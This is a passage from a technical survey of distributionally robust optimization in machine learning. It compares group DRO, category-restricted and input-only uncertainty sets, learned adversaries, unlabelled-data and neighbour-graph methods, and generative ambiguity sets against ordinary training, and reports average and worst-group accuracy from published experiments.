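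A simple way to judge a compromise between two trained models is to compare it with choosing randomly between them for each prediction. In the tuned Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, using the group DRO model for a random 54% of predictions and the ordinary model for the rest would give an average accuracy of 95.1%. Worst-group accuracy would be about 79% if both models do worst on the same group. Drawing training examples equally from all groups was a much better compromise, with the same average accuracy and 88.0% on the worst group.

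On CelebA and MultiNLI, however, equal sampling had no higher average accuracy than group DRO, and its worst-group accuracy was lower. So a method that theoretically lies between two extremes does not necessarily give a good trade-off.

The right compromise also depends on how far the population will shift. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated examples and then rotated the rule that generated the labels. Without rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust model did best. Part of its advantage may come from making less confident predictions, because a full rotation reverses the labels and confident predictions then incur the largest losses.

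Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways of choosing the divergence and the radius when the size of the shift is unknown. One divides the data into five equal groups by the value of the answer, trains on 80% of each group, and keeps the settings with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out parts. The other uses a small extra dataset from a group known to fare worse than average. In simulations, both gave good results for the worst-off groups with a moderate rise in average loss. Both methods use variation within the available data as a proxy for future shifts, and the formal guarantee covers only the distributions in the chosen ball.

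## What is gained by saying in advance which shifts can happen?

If we know how a population can change, we can build that knowledge into the uncertainty set. For example, a hospital might expect some diseases to become more common while each disease looks the same as before. Ruling out other shifts reduces over-pessimism, and in several published tests the resulting classifiers performed much better under the expected shift. But their average accuracy usually fell further than with unrestricted reweighting, which often produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

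### Letting only the mix of categories change

Hu and colleagues blame the failure of f-divergence DRO in classification on an adversary that can set every example's weight separately. In their remedy, the user sorts the training data into categories $z$, such as classes, subtypes of a disease, or the times and places of data collection. Only the proportions of the categories may change, while the distribution within each one stays fixed:

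$$q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z),\qquad q(z)\neq p(z).$$

The adversary now chooses one weight $w(z)=q(z)/p(z)$ per category. With $R_z(\theta)$ for the average loss in category $z$, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z p(z)f(w(z))\le\delta,\quad \sum_z p(z)w(z)=1.$$

If $\delta$ is large enough, the adversary can put all the weight on one category, and the problem becomes group DRO. A smaller $\delta$ limits how far the proportions can move.

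The worst weights are easy to compute. For the KL divergence, $w(z)$ is proportional to $e^{R_z/\gamma}$, and a short search finds the value of $\gamma$ at which the limit $\delta$ holds exactly. For the chi-squared divergence, let $R$ be the overall average loss and $S$ the spread of the category losses around it. Then

$$w(z)=1+\sqrt\delta\,\frac{R_z-R}{S},\qquad S=\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

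as long as no weight comes out negative. Substituting these weights gives a worst-case loss of

$$R+\sqrt\delta\,S.$$

The corresponding formula for free reweighting contains the spread of the loss over individual examples. Here only differences between categories count.

One classifier in the earlier example is wrong about everyone in a group making up 10% of the population, and the other is wrong about 11% of every group. At $\delta=0.5$, their worst-case errors under free reweighting were 31% and 33%. If only the proportions of the groups can shift, their worst-case errors are 31% and 11%, so the second classifier now ranks far ahead.

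### What the restriction cost and gained

Hu and colleagues tested this structured version in the same twelve comparisons as unrestricted DRO, with a KL ball of radius 0.5. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column shows the break-even probability of the ordinary classifier's worst shift, calculated with the earlier formula. As before, the true threshold may be lower.

| Dataset and shift | Average, ordinary | Average, structured | Under shift, ordinary | Under shift, structured | Break-even chance |
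|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 30% |
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 23% |
| Fourclass, classes | 24.0 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 29.5 | 30% |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | none needed |
| 20 Newsgroups, classes | 28.9 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 59% |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 39.6 | no gain |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 26% |
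| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 82% |
| 20 Newsgroups, subcategories | 19.0 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 49% |
| Satimage, subcategories | 36.4 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 50.5 | 27% |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65% |
| MNIST, subcategories | 13.3 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 60% |

On the Adult data, error under the shift fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Structured training had lower error under the shifts than unrestricted DRO in all twelve comparisons, but higher average error in ten. Restricting the shifts therefore did not reduce the loss of average accuracy, though it usually gave real protection against them. On MNIST with class shifts, accuracy under the shift rose by 0.6 points while average accuracy fell by 2.7, a poor trade-off unless the shift is almost certain.

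The test also favoured the method, because the shifts used the same categories and radius as training. Naming the wrong categories would reduce average accuracy by a similar amount without the benefit. The radius is easier to choose, since cross-validation can estimate both $R$ and $S$. Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting $\delta$ in training until the balance between $R$ and $S$ is acceptable.

### Shifts in the inputs alone

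In many tasks the kinds of input may become more or less common while the right answer to each stays the same. A photograph of a waterbird on land shows a waterbird however often such photographs occur. Duchi and colleagues limit the adversary to shifts of this kind, and to subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the whole. They show that the worst-case loss is then

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\mid x]-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

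This is CVaR applied to the expected loss at each input, so random noise in single examples does not affect it.

Suppose one classifier is wrong 20% of the time at every input because the labels are partly random. Another is always wrong on one kind of input, which makes up 15% of the population, and is right about everything else. At $\alpha=0.2$, the ordinary CVaR error is 100% for the first classifier and 75% for the second, so minimizing it selects the second. The input-only version is 20% for the first and still 75% for the second, so minimizing it selects the first.

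Most inputs appear only once in the data, so nobody can observe their expected loss. If several annotators label each input, averaging the labels solves the problem. Otherwise, the method makes the adversary give similar weights to similar inputs, which stops it from singling out one noisy example. A smoothness parameter controls how quickly the weights may change with distance. At one extreme the method becomes ordinary training, and at the other it becomes DRO over inputs and answers together.

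The guarantee is weak when there are many features. In the version that Duchi and colleagues recommend, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $n$ examples and $d$ features, so with ten features it takes 2,048 times as much data to halve the bound. The method did much better in their simulations than the bound suggests. With 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than either ordinary training or unrestricted DRO.

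They also predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data and split the people in seven ways, such as by age or race. For each split, they measured the error on the worse-off side. Ordinary training had an error of about 38% in six splits and 44.6% in the split between young and older people. Two versions of unrestricted DRO raised these errors by 1.2 to 10.9 points. The input-only method, with its better smoothness setting, lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six splits and raised the error by 0.4 points in the split between young and older people. These gains are small, and they cover only the worse-off sides, so they don't show how much average accuracy is lost by training for robustness.

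In another test, the models rated how similar two words are. All of them had a low average error, but the model trained the ordinary way did little better than chance on about 5% of the word pairs. Unrestricted DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and the input-only method cut it further. The input-only method also did best when Duchi and colleagues trained models to rate red wines and tested them on white wines, even though white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines.

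The assumption that answers stay the same fails when something unrecorded affects them. Two people with the same criminal record may have different chances of reoffending because one has a steady income. If income differs between groups, the right prediction for the same recorded features differs too. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a parameter for how much hidden factors can change the expected loss at an input. In their simulation, higher settings helped more as the hidden factor became more important. But the user has to guess the setting, and a very high one turns the method back into unrestricted DRO.

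### Learning the adversary

When nobody can name the categories, a second model can learn which kinds of example to emphasise. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a language model as this second model, called the adversary. The adversary learns to give a higher probability to the kinds of text that the classifier gets wrong, while a KL constraint keeps it close to the training data. Each training example's weight is its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the adversary's initial version.

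Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the language model with a network that outputs the weights directly. The network gives each example in a batch a score $f_\psi(x_i,y_i)$, which determines the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}}.$$

On each batch, the adversary takes one small step to increase $\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i$, where the second term discourages uneven weights, and the classifier takes one small step to reduce the weighted loss.

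Because the weights depend on an example's content and not only on its loss, such an adversary can less easily pick out scattered wrong labels. When the team replaced the labels of 10% of examples with random ones, average accuracy under ordinary reweighting methods fell from about 85% to 65%. With the learned adversary, it fell by about 5 points.

The next table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. BiasedSST contains film reviews, and nearly all those with "so," added at the start have the same sentiment. FDCL18 contains tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam, grouped by label and dialect. Only group DRO used group labels.

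| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1 / 2.2 | 81.6 / 19.6 | 89.2 / 68.3 | 95.9 / 40.3 |
| KL DRO | 92.5 / 28.1 | 81.2 / 17.5 | 90.5 / 72.2 | 95.7 / 43.3 |
| Language-model adversary | 84.2 / 35.0 | 79.9 / 30.3 | – | – |
| Learned weights | 86.6 / 50.7 | 76.6 / 53.5 | 90.2 / 73.5 | 93.1 / 55.8 |
| Group DRO | 77.9 / 67.7 | 72.4 / 55.2 | 89.1 / 85.6 | 92.6 / 89.2 |

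On all four datasets, learned weights gave lower average accuracy but higher worst-group accuracy than KL DRO, much as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Learned weights lost about half as much average accuracy as group DRO on the two text datasets. Their worst-group accuracy came within two points of group DRO's on FDCL18 but fell 33 points short on CelebA.

It is hard to say which shifts this adversary represents. In a small simulation, the team gave the adversary several updates for each update of the classifier, which brings it closer to the true worst case. Worst-group accuracy then fell, especially with the largest adversaries. The robustness therefore depends partly on not fully optimising the adversary, and nobody can write down the uncertainty set it protects against.

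A learned adversary also helps with choosing a model when there are no group labels. On BiasedSST, choosing the saved version with the lowest average validation error gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Choosing by testing every saved version against all the saved adversaries gave 32%, compared with 51% when choosing with group labels.

On DWMW17, another collection of tweets, the language-model adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.7%. This result may be fragile, because when the team used group labels to choose the model, which should have favoured the worst group, worst-group and average accuracy were both about 63%.

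*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) makes the assumption more explicit. The user picks a family of generative models, and the method searches for the worst case only within that family. It measures the size of a shift with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that needs only samples. The user still has to know which family contains the realistic shifts.

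### When the groups are wrong or unknown

Group DRO assumes that the examples in each group represent the group well. That is doubtful for the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, a group with only 56 examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* therefore also lets the examples within a group move, by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ examples. Distance is measured between the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and labels stay fixed. On Waterbirds, examples in the smallest group can move about eight times as far as those in the largest.

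This enlarges the uncertainty set only where data are scarce. The limit applies to each example, so the adversary cannot move a few examples very far, as it did when it flattened the logistic regression. The paper reports that its method stays accurate when the rare groups themselves change, while earlier robust methods fail.

More often, nobody has recorded the groups. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) adjusts a finished model while it makes predictions, without group labels or retraining. It lists its worst-group accuracy beside published results, and the comparison shows how much group labels help. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Last-layer retraining keeps an ordinary network and refits only its final layer on data with groups of equal size.

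| Method | Group labels needed | Retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | none | none | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | none | none | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Just Train Twice | validation data | full | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation data | last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | full | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The Waterbirds results in the first two rows come from a smaller network, which exaggerates the gap on that dataset. Even so, a modest number of group labels seems to bring most of the benefit of labeling the whole training set.

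*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups during training. It averages the features of each class and scores every example by how much closer it lies to its own class average than to the other. Low-scoring examples tend to be those whose background or other shortcut feature is typical of the other class. The method splits the data at the median score and adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's outputs would improve its fit to either half. It then refits the last layer of each saved version of the model on validation data with groups of equal size, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

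Averaged over the benchmarks, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for published methods that use the same group labels. Wang and colleagues also prove that a bound for the two halves carries over to the real groups if each real group closely resembles one of the halves. But waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, and so at most 2.4% of either half. Neither half can closely resemble that group, so the condition fails and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

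A small set of examples with reliable group labels can also make it possible to tell rare cases from mislabelled ones, which cannot be done from the training data alone. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* estimates how each example without a group label would affect performance on such a set, and weights it accordingly. When the researchers assigned wrong class labels to as many as 40% of the examples without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The researchers recommend spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set.

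Group definitions need not be perfect, at least in easy cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared true group labels with labels inferred by a program. On the Squares dataset, the inferred labels were almost all correct, and both sets of labels gave nearly the same results. Fodeh and colleagues grouped their patient messages in five ways, from coarse to fine, and their variant of group DRO gave similar results for neighbouring levels of detail.

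### When some groups are harder to predict

Group DRO can go wrong even with correct groups if one group is harder for any model to predict, as with the two hospitals earlier. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that missing information can cause this difference in difficulty. Suppose two groups of patients come from the same population, but one group has had additional tests. The best achievable loss for the group with more tests is never higher than for the other group, and is usually lower. The paper therefore uses the regret criterion of Agarwal and Zhang.

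Their algorithm becomes expensive with many groups, because it fits a separate model to each. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, found a way around this for squared loss. Let $h(x)$ be the model's prediction and $h_0(x)$ the true average answer for input $x$. Within any group,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h(x)-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)].$$

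Hastings and colleagues avoid the last term, which is the irreducible noise, by minimising

$$\max_g\ \max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[2\,(y-h(x))\,f(x)-f(x)^2\big],$$

where the function $f$ searches for a systematic error in the predictions. Random noise averages out of the first term, so it does not raise the result.

In Agarwal and Zhang's example, the two distributions have means of 0.1 and 0.5. If the model predicts a constant $h$ and $f$ is also a constant, the inner maximum for a distribution with mean $\mu$ is $(\mu-h)^2$. This is 0.04 for both distributions when $h=0.3$, so the method gives $h=0.3$. Minimising regret gives the same value, but this method doesn't need to fit a model to each distribution first.

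In principle, the method still requires training a separate $f$ for every group. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues simplify the objective to avoid most of this extra training. On CelebA, their method performed about as well as minimising regret directly and took less time.

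## Can the data show which shifts are realistic?

Even when the likely shifts aren't known in advance, data can rule out some distributions in an uncertainty set. Unlabelled cases show which inputs occur, and the training inputs show which examples are similar. Compared with standard DRO, methods that use this information made more confident predictions or reacted less to wrong labels in published tests, so they reduce over-pessimism. However, they do not reliably restore average accuracy, which improved in some tests but fell by about ten points in another.

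### Matching unlabelled data

A hospital may have thousands of scans but diagnoses for only a few of them. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* uses the unlabelled inputs to shrink a Wasserstein ball. A distribution stays in the uncertainty set only if it meets three conditions:

- It lies within the radius $\varepsilon$ of the labelled data.
- Its inputs follow the distribution of the unlabelled inputs.
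- The share of each label falls within a given range.

The adversary can now change only which labels go with the inputs that occur, and can no longer move an input to a region with no data.

The earlier one-feature example shows the effect. Every case lies at $+1$ or $-1$, and its label has the same sign. Suppose that half the unlabelled cases lie at each position and that each label has a share of exactly 50%. If labels cannot change, the adversary can create a mismatched case only by carrying it across the gap, a distance of 2. It can do this to a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the cases, and each one adds $\beta$ to the loss. For positive weights, the objective is

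$$\log(1+e^{-\beta})+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\beta,$$

with half the earlier penalty. At a radius of 0.5, where the unrestricted ball pushed every prediction to 50%, the model now gives the correct class a probability of 75%. Its predictions reach 50% only at a radius of 1.

Training uses the dual problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over prices. If the user knows the label shares $p_k$ exactly and has $N$ labelled examples $z_i$, the worst-case loss is

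$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,u,\,v}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_i u_i+\sum_k p_k v_k+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{i,k}\big\{\ell(\theta;(x,k))-\lambda\,c((x,k),z_i)-u_i-v_k\big\}\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an unlabelled input and $c$ is the transport cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ applies to each unit of transport, $u_i$ to the use of labelled example $i$, and $v_k$ to label $k$. For each unlabelled input, the maximum is the highest loss over all labels and labelled examples, after subtracting the multiplier terms. A training step draws a batch of unlabelled inputs, finds these maxima, and adjusts the model and the multipliers together to lower the total.

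Any choice of Lagrange multipliers gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee therefore holds even if training stops early, provided the uncertainty set contains the true distribution. Estimating the expectation from unlabelled cases adds an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

### Choosing a radius when the set can be empty

If the radius is too small, no distribution meets all three conditions, because the unlabelled inputs lie in different places from the labelled ones and matching them takes a minimum amount of transport. In the earlier example with 30 features and 20 training cases, a new case lies about 6 units from its nearest training case, so no distribution meets the conditions for any radius below about 6. This is easy to detect because the dual objective then falls without limit.

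The minimum also helps explain why the method works. In an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the adversary can use the whole radius to raise the loss. Here it must use the minimum to move cases to where inputs really occur, so only the rest of the radius is available for harmful changes.

As the radius grew above the minimum, performance on new data stayed flat until the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Frogner and colleagues therefore recommend the largest radius that keeps confidence above a threshold. In their experiments, a median confidence of 70% on the unlabelled cases often allowed a radius large enough to include the true distribution. This is a rule of thumb, since a model's confidence does not measure how far the labelled sample lies from the true distribution.

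The team tested the method in the comparison of guarantees described earlier, using the same radius as standard Wasserstein DRO. They tried a strong prior, which gives the exact label shares, and a weak prior, which gives 95% confidence ranges estimated from the labelled sample. With either prior, the method produced useful classifiers and guarantees on every dataset, at sample sizes where standard Wasserstein DRO produced neither. The strong prior needed fewer labelled cases to do so. Under the weak prior, ten cases of each label give a 95% range of 27% to 73% for a label's share, which leaves the adversary a lot of freedom. With 500 of each, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%.

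These results are good evidence that unlabelled data reduce over-pessimism. They are less informative about average accuracy, because the main comparison is with Wasserstein DRO and covers guarantees and confidence, not accuracy relative to ordinary training.

The method also assumes that future inputs will resemble the unlabelled ones. In Waterbirds, a photograph shows both the bird and the background, so fixing the distribution of photographs also fixes the share of every group. The set therefore excludes any population where waterbirds on land are more common, which is the shift that group DRO guards against. Unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will be used would help, because they would already contain the new mix of groups.

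Computing time may limit the method to small labelled datasets, because each step compares every unlabelled input in the batch with every labelled example. With a batch of 100 photographs, the 162,770 labelled photographs in CelebA and two possible labels, each step requires about 33 million comparisons.

### Letting weight move only between neighbours

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes over-pessimism to distances that ignore the shape of the data. Data with many features often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A Wasserstein adversary can move examples off that surface, while an f-divergence adversary can shift weight between any two examples, however different they are.

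Their method, Geometric Wasserstein DRO, links each training example to its $k$ nearest neighbours and lets weight move only along these links. It needs no data beyond the training set, but it assumes that nearby examples deserve similar weights. Let $p_i$ be the weight of example $i$, $\ell_i$ its loss and $w_{ij}$ the strength of its link to example $j$. The weights change according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\sim i}w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j)+\tau\sum_{j\sim i}w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\log p_j-\log p_i),$$

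where the sums run over the neighbours of $i$, and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the current weight of whichever example gives up weight on that link. The first sum moves weight towards neighbours with higher losses. The second evens the weights out, and $\tau$ sets its strength.

If a mislabelled example has a loss of 1 and its five neighbours have a loss of 0, then with $\tau=0$ the five can pass all their weight to it. Their other neighbours also have a loss of 0 and so pass nothing to them. The mislabelled example's weight can therefore rise at most sixfold, however long the flow runs. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, an adversary with no limit on reweighting could raise it 10,000-fold. A positive $\tau$ softens the sixfold limit, because some weight then flows back to the five neighbours.

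The same rule can leave a real group unprotected. If no link joins a rare group to the rest of the data, the group cannot gain weight and keeps its original share.

This distance has no simple formula, so the algorithm runs the flow for a fixed time instead of fixing a radius. It then takes one step to lower the weighted loss and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the flow's result and the true worst case at the radius reached shrinks exponentially with time. The user sets the running time, which only indirectly determines the size of shift to guard against.

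### What the neighbour graph cost

Liu and colleagues first simulated 10,000 cases with a misleading feature, which rises with the answer in the 95% majority and falls with it in the 5% minority. Five other features determine the answer in the same way in every group. The table gives root-mean-square errors for linear models. The average column combines the majority and minority in their training proportions, and the next column covers six test groups in which the misleading feature falls with the answer, as it does in the minority.

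| Method | Majority | Minority | Average | Six test groups | Distance from true coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.384 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.423 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.384 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.424 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.434 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.367 |
| KL DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.394 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.319 |
| Geometric Wasserstein DRO | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.493 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.033 |

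The geometric method had the lowest error on the minority and the highest on the majority. Its average error was 28% higher than with ordinary training, while KL DRO's was 3% higher. The geometric method has a lower squared error than the ordinary model only if the minority makes up more than about 20% of future cases.

The model's coefficients are close to the true ones, so it has almost stopped using the misleading feature. It loses average accuracy because that feature helps predict the answer for 95% of the training cases, not because the model is too pessimistic. The background and the bird's shape conflict in the same way in the earlier example.

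The graph did help with noise. When the team added errors to 20 of the 10,000 answers, KL DRO's minority error rose from 0.713 to 0.879, slightly worse than ordinary training's 0.845. The geometric method's rose only from 0.492 to 0.537.

The method gave similar results with 5 and 20 neighbours, but at $k=100$ the graph joined the majority and the minority so closely that the method could no longer separate them. Minority error rose to 0.673 and majority error fell to 0.379, both close to KL DRO's figures, while average error fell to 0.40. Liu and colleagues prove that linking every pair of examples and removing the limit on the radius turns the method into a form of KL DRO.

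A second simulation tested classification with 300 features. An attribute matched the label in 85% of the training cases, in 50% of the cases in one test population, and in none in the other. Accuracy changes linearly with this percentage, so the two test results also determine accuracy on the training mix, shown in the first column. All figures are in per cent.

| Method | 85% match | 50% match | 0% match | 0% match, 4% wrong training labels |
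|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7 | 57.3 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 86.8 | 57.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| KL DRO | 87.4 | 65.4 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 79.7 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| Geometric Wasserstein DRO | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 70.3 |

The geometric method lowers average accuracy by 9.8 points but raises accuracy by 61.4 points when the attribute never matches. By the earlier formula, it breaks even when the share of mismatched cases added to the training mix is 14%. KL DRO protects far less but does not lower average accuracy.

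A similar pattern appeared on coloured MNIST digits, where the link between colour and label reversed at test time. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 86.7% of the training images and 11.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 71.7% and 69.6% for one trained with the geometric method.

On radar data with one easy class and one hard class, however, accuracy rose on both, from 95.2% to 96.2% on the easy class and from 48.1% to 74.1% on the hard one. The two classes are equally common, so average accuracy rose from about 72% to 85%. KL DRO raised it to about 81%. The ordinary model misclassified about half of the hard class, so there was room to improve on that class without losing accuracy on the easy one.

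### Calibrating the loss for noise

Two years later, the same group studied the problem for regression in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They identify excessive focus on noisy examples as a probable root cause of DRO's low confidence, poor parameter estimates and poor performance on new data. Their method uses the geometry of the data to set calibration terms that adjust the worst-case objective, whereas trimming drops the highest losses.

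Calibration terms usually work like the constants that Słowik and Bottou subtract from each distribution's loss. A made-up correction shows how an example's neighbours can help distinguish mislabelled examples from rare groups. It subtracts from each example's loss half the amount by which that loss exceeds the neighbours' average. A mislabelled example with a loss of 1 and neighbours at 0 then has a corrected loss of 0.5. A member of a rare group whose neighbours also have a loss of 1 keeps its loss of 1, so the adversary gives it more weight than the mislabelled example.

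The paper also connects its objective to the Helmholtz free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. The adversary in the 2022 method maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

This is the same as minimising free energy if the negative loss is the energy and $\tau$ is the temperature. With no other limits, the best weights take the same exponential form as in KL DRO, $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. An example with a loss of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0 at $\tau=1$, and about 22,000 times at $\tau=0.1$. Entropy controls how concentrated the weights are, but on its own it gives noisy examples and members of a rare group the same weight if their losses are equal.

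In the group's experiments, the calibrated method did better than conventional DRO methods, but this does not show that its average accuracy matches that of ordinary training. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) also warns that the right calibration terms are hard to find and depend on the application, so much of the original problem remains in choosing them. Using the data's geometry replaces some of this guesswork with an assumption that noisy examples look different from their neighbours. That assumption fails when errors affect a whole cluster, such as when a clinic mislabels every scan from one machine.

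### Making some changes more expensive

Wasserstein methods usually assign the same transport cost to a one-unit change in any feature. Stable Adversarial Learning, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues mention, instead learns the transport cost from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals.

Logistic regression shows why the cost matters. Suppose that labels stay fixed and that moving feature $j$ by one unit costs $w_j$. The penalty on the weights then changes from $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert$ to

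$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{w_j^2}}.$$

The higher the cost of moving a feature, the smaller its penalty. In the one-feature example, a cost of 10 has the same effect as reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.05, and it raises the probability the model gives the correct class from 50% to 95%. A high cost makes sense for a feature that predicts the answer in the same way in every environment.

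Setting different costs for different features can restore average accuracy that the model lost because the penalty shrank the weights of reliable features. It cannot restore accuracy that came from an unreliable feature, since a low cost makes the model use that feature less. The data can reveal that a feature is unreliable only if its relationship to the label changes between environments. If waterbirds appear against water in every collection of photographs, the background looks like a stable feature.

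In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues use knowledge from other data sources to make up for a small sample. They limit how far the adversary can move inputs along directions learned from those sources, which makes the uncertainty set smaller. In a linear model, suppose an older study suggests the weights $b$, and the adversary cannot move inputs in the direction of $b$. The penalty then applies only to the part of the model's weights $\beta$ that is perpendicular to $b$. A very large radius therefore pushes $\beta$ towards a multiple of $b$ instead of towards zero, where the model would ignore the inputs. This can improve average accuracy if the old relationship still holds. If it does not, a large radius keeps the model close to the wrong weights.

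Cost-aware sets exclude distributions based on the loss itself. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and an ordinary model has an average loss of 0.20 on 1,000 held-out cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true loss is below 0.239 with 95% confidence, so the learner can discard every distribution on which that model's loss would exceed 0.239. Because the ordinary model is still available, DRO can guarantee a loss of at most 0.239 over the remaining set. This limits how much average performance robust training can lose, whatever the number of features. The method requires held-out data from the population where the model will be used, and it gives no protection if that population changes enough to raise the ordinary model's loss above 0.239.

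### Sets that a generative model can produce

In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, described earlier, the user chooses a family of generative models to search for the worst case. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, instead limit the set by how well a generator still fits the training data. Their main version uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Let $P_\phi$ be the distribution that it generates with parameters $\phi$, and let $J(\phi)$ be its denoising error on the training data. The problem is

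$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\phi}[\ell(\theta;z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi)\le\varepsilon.$$

The algorithm adjusts the generator to produce examples with higher losses, applying a penalty that grows while $J$ exceeds the limit. It then generates a dataset, trains the predictor on it and repeats the process.

Wen and Yang prove that the limit on $J$ also limits the KL divergence $D(\hat P\,\|\,P_\phi)$, apart from terms that do not depend on $\phi$. This limit allows $P_\phi to include cases missing from the training data. KL DRO rules out such cases because it limits the divergence in the other direction.

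But the bound alone does not make the new cases realistic. If 90% of a distribution matches the training data and the other 10% is arbitrary, the reversed divergence is still at most $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$. The generator must have learned to produce realistic cases. It may also be unable to produce a shift that occurs in practice. Wen and Yang show that the error in the worst-case loss can grow with the distance between that shift and the closest distribution the generator can produce.

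The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity. They were trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | California, 2022 | Average of 14 datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0183 | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0073 | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
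| KL DRO | 0.0086 | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary model fine-tuned with generated data | 0.0078 | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein ball inside a generator's internal representation | 0.0069 | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Wen and Yang's method | 0.0047 | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The new method reduced the average error by 64% compared with ordinary training. Fine-tuning on generated data, without an adversary, achieved about three fifths of that reduction, so much of the benefit may come from more varied training data.

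None of the test sets follows the training distribution, so how much average accuracy is lost to robustness remains unknown. On the closest set, California in 2022, the error fell by almost three quarters, which gives some reason for optimism. But the ordinary model was probably weak, because every alternative more than halved its error on that set.

### Limiting how much rare events can grow

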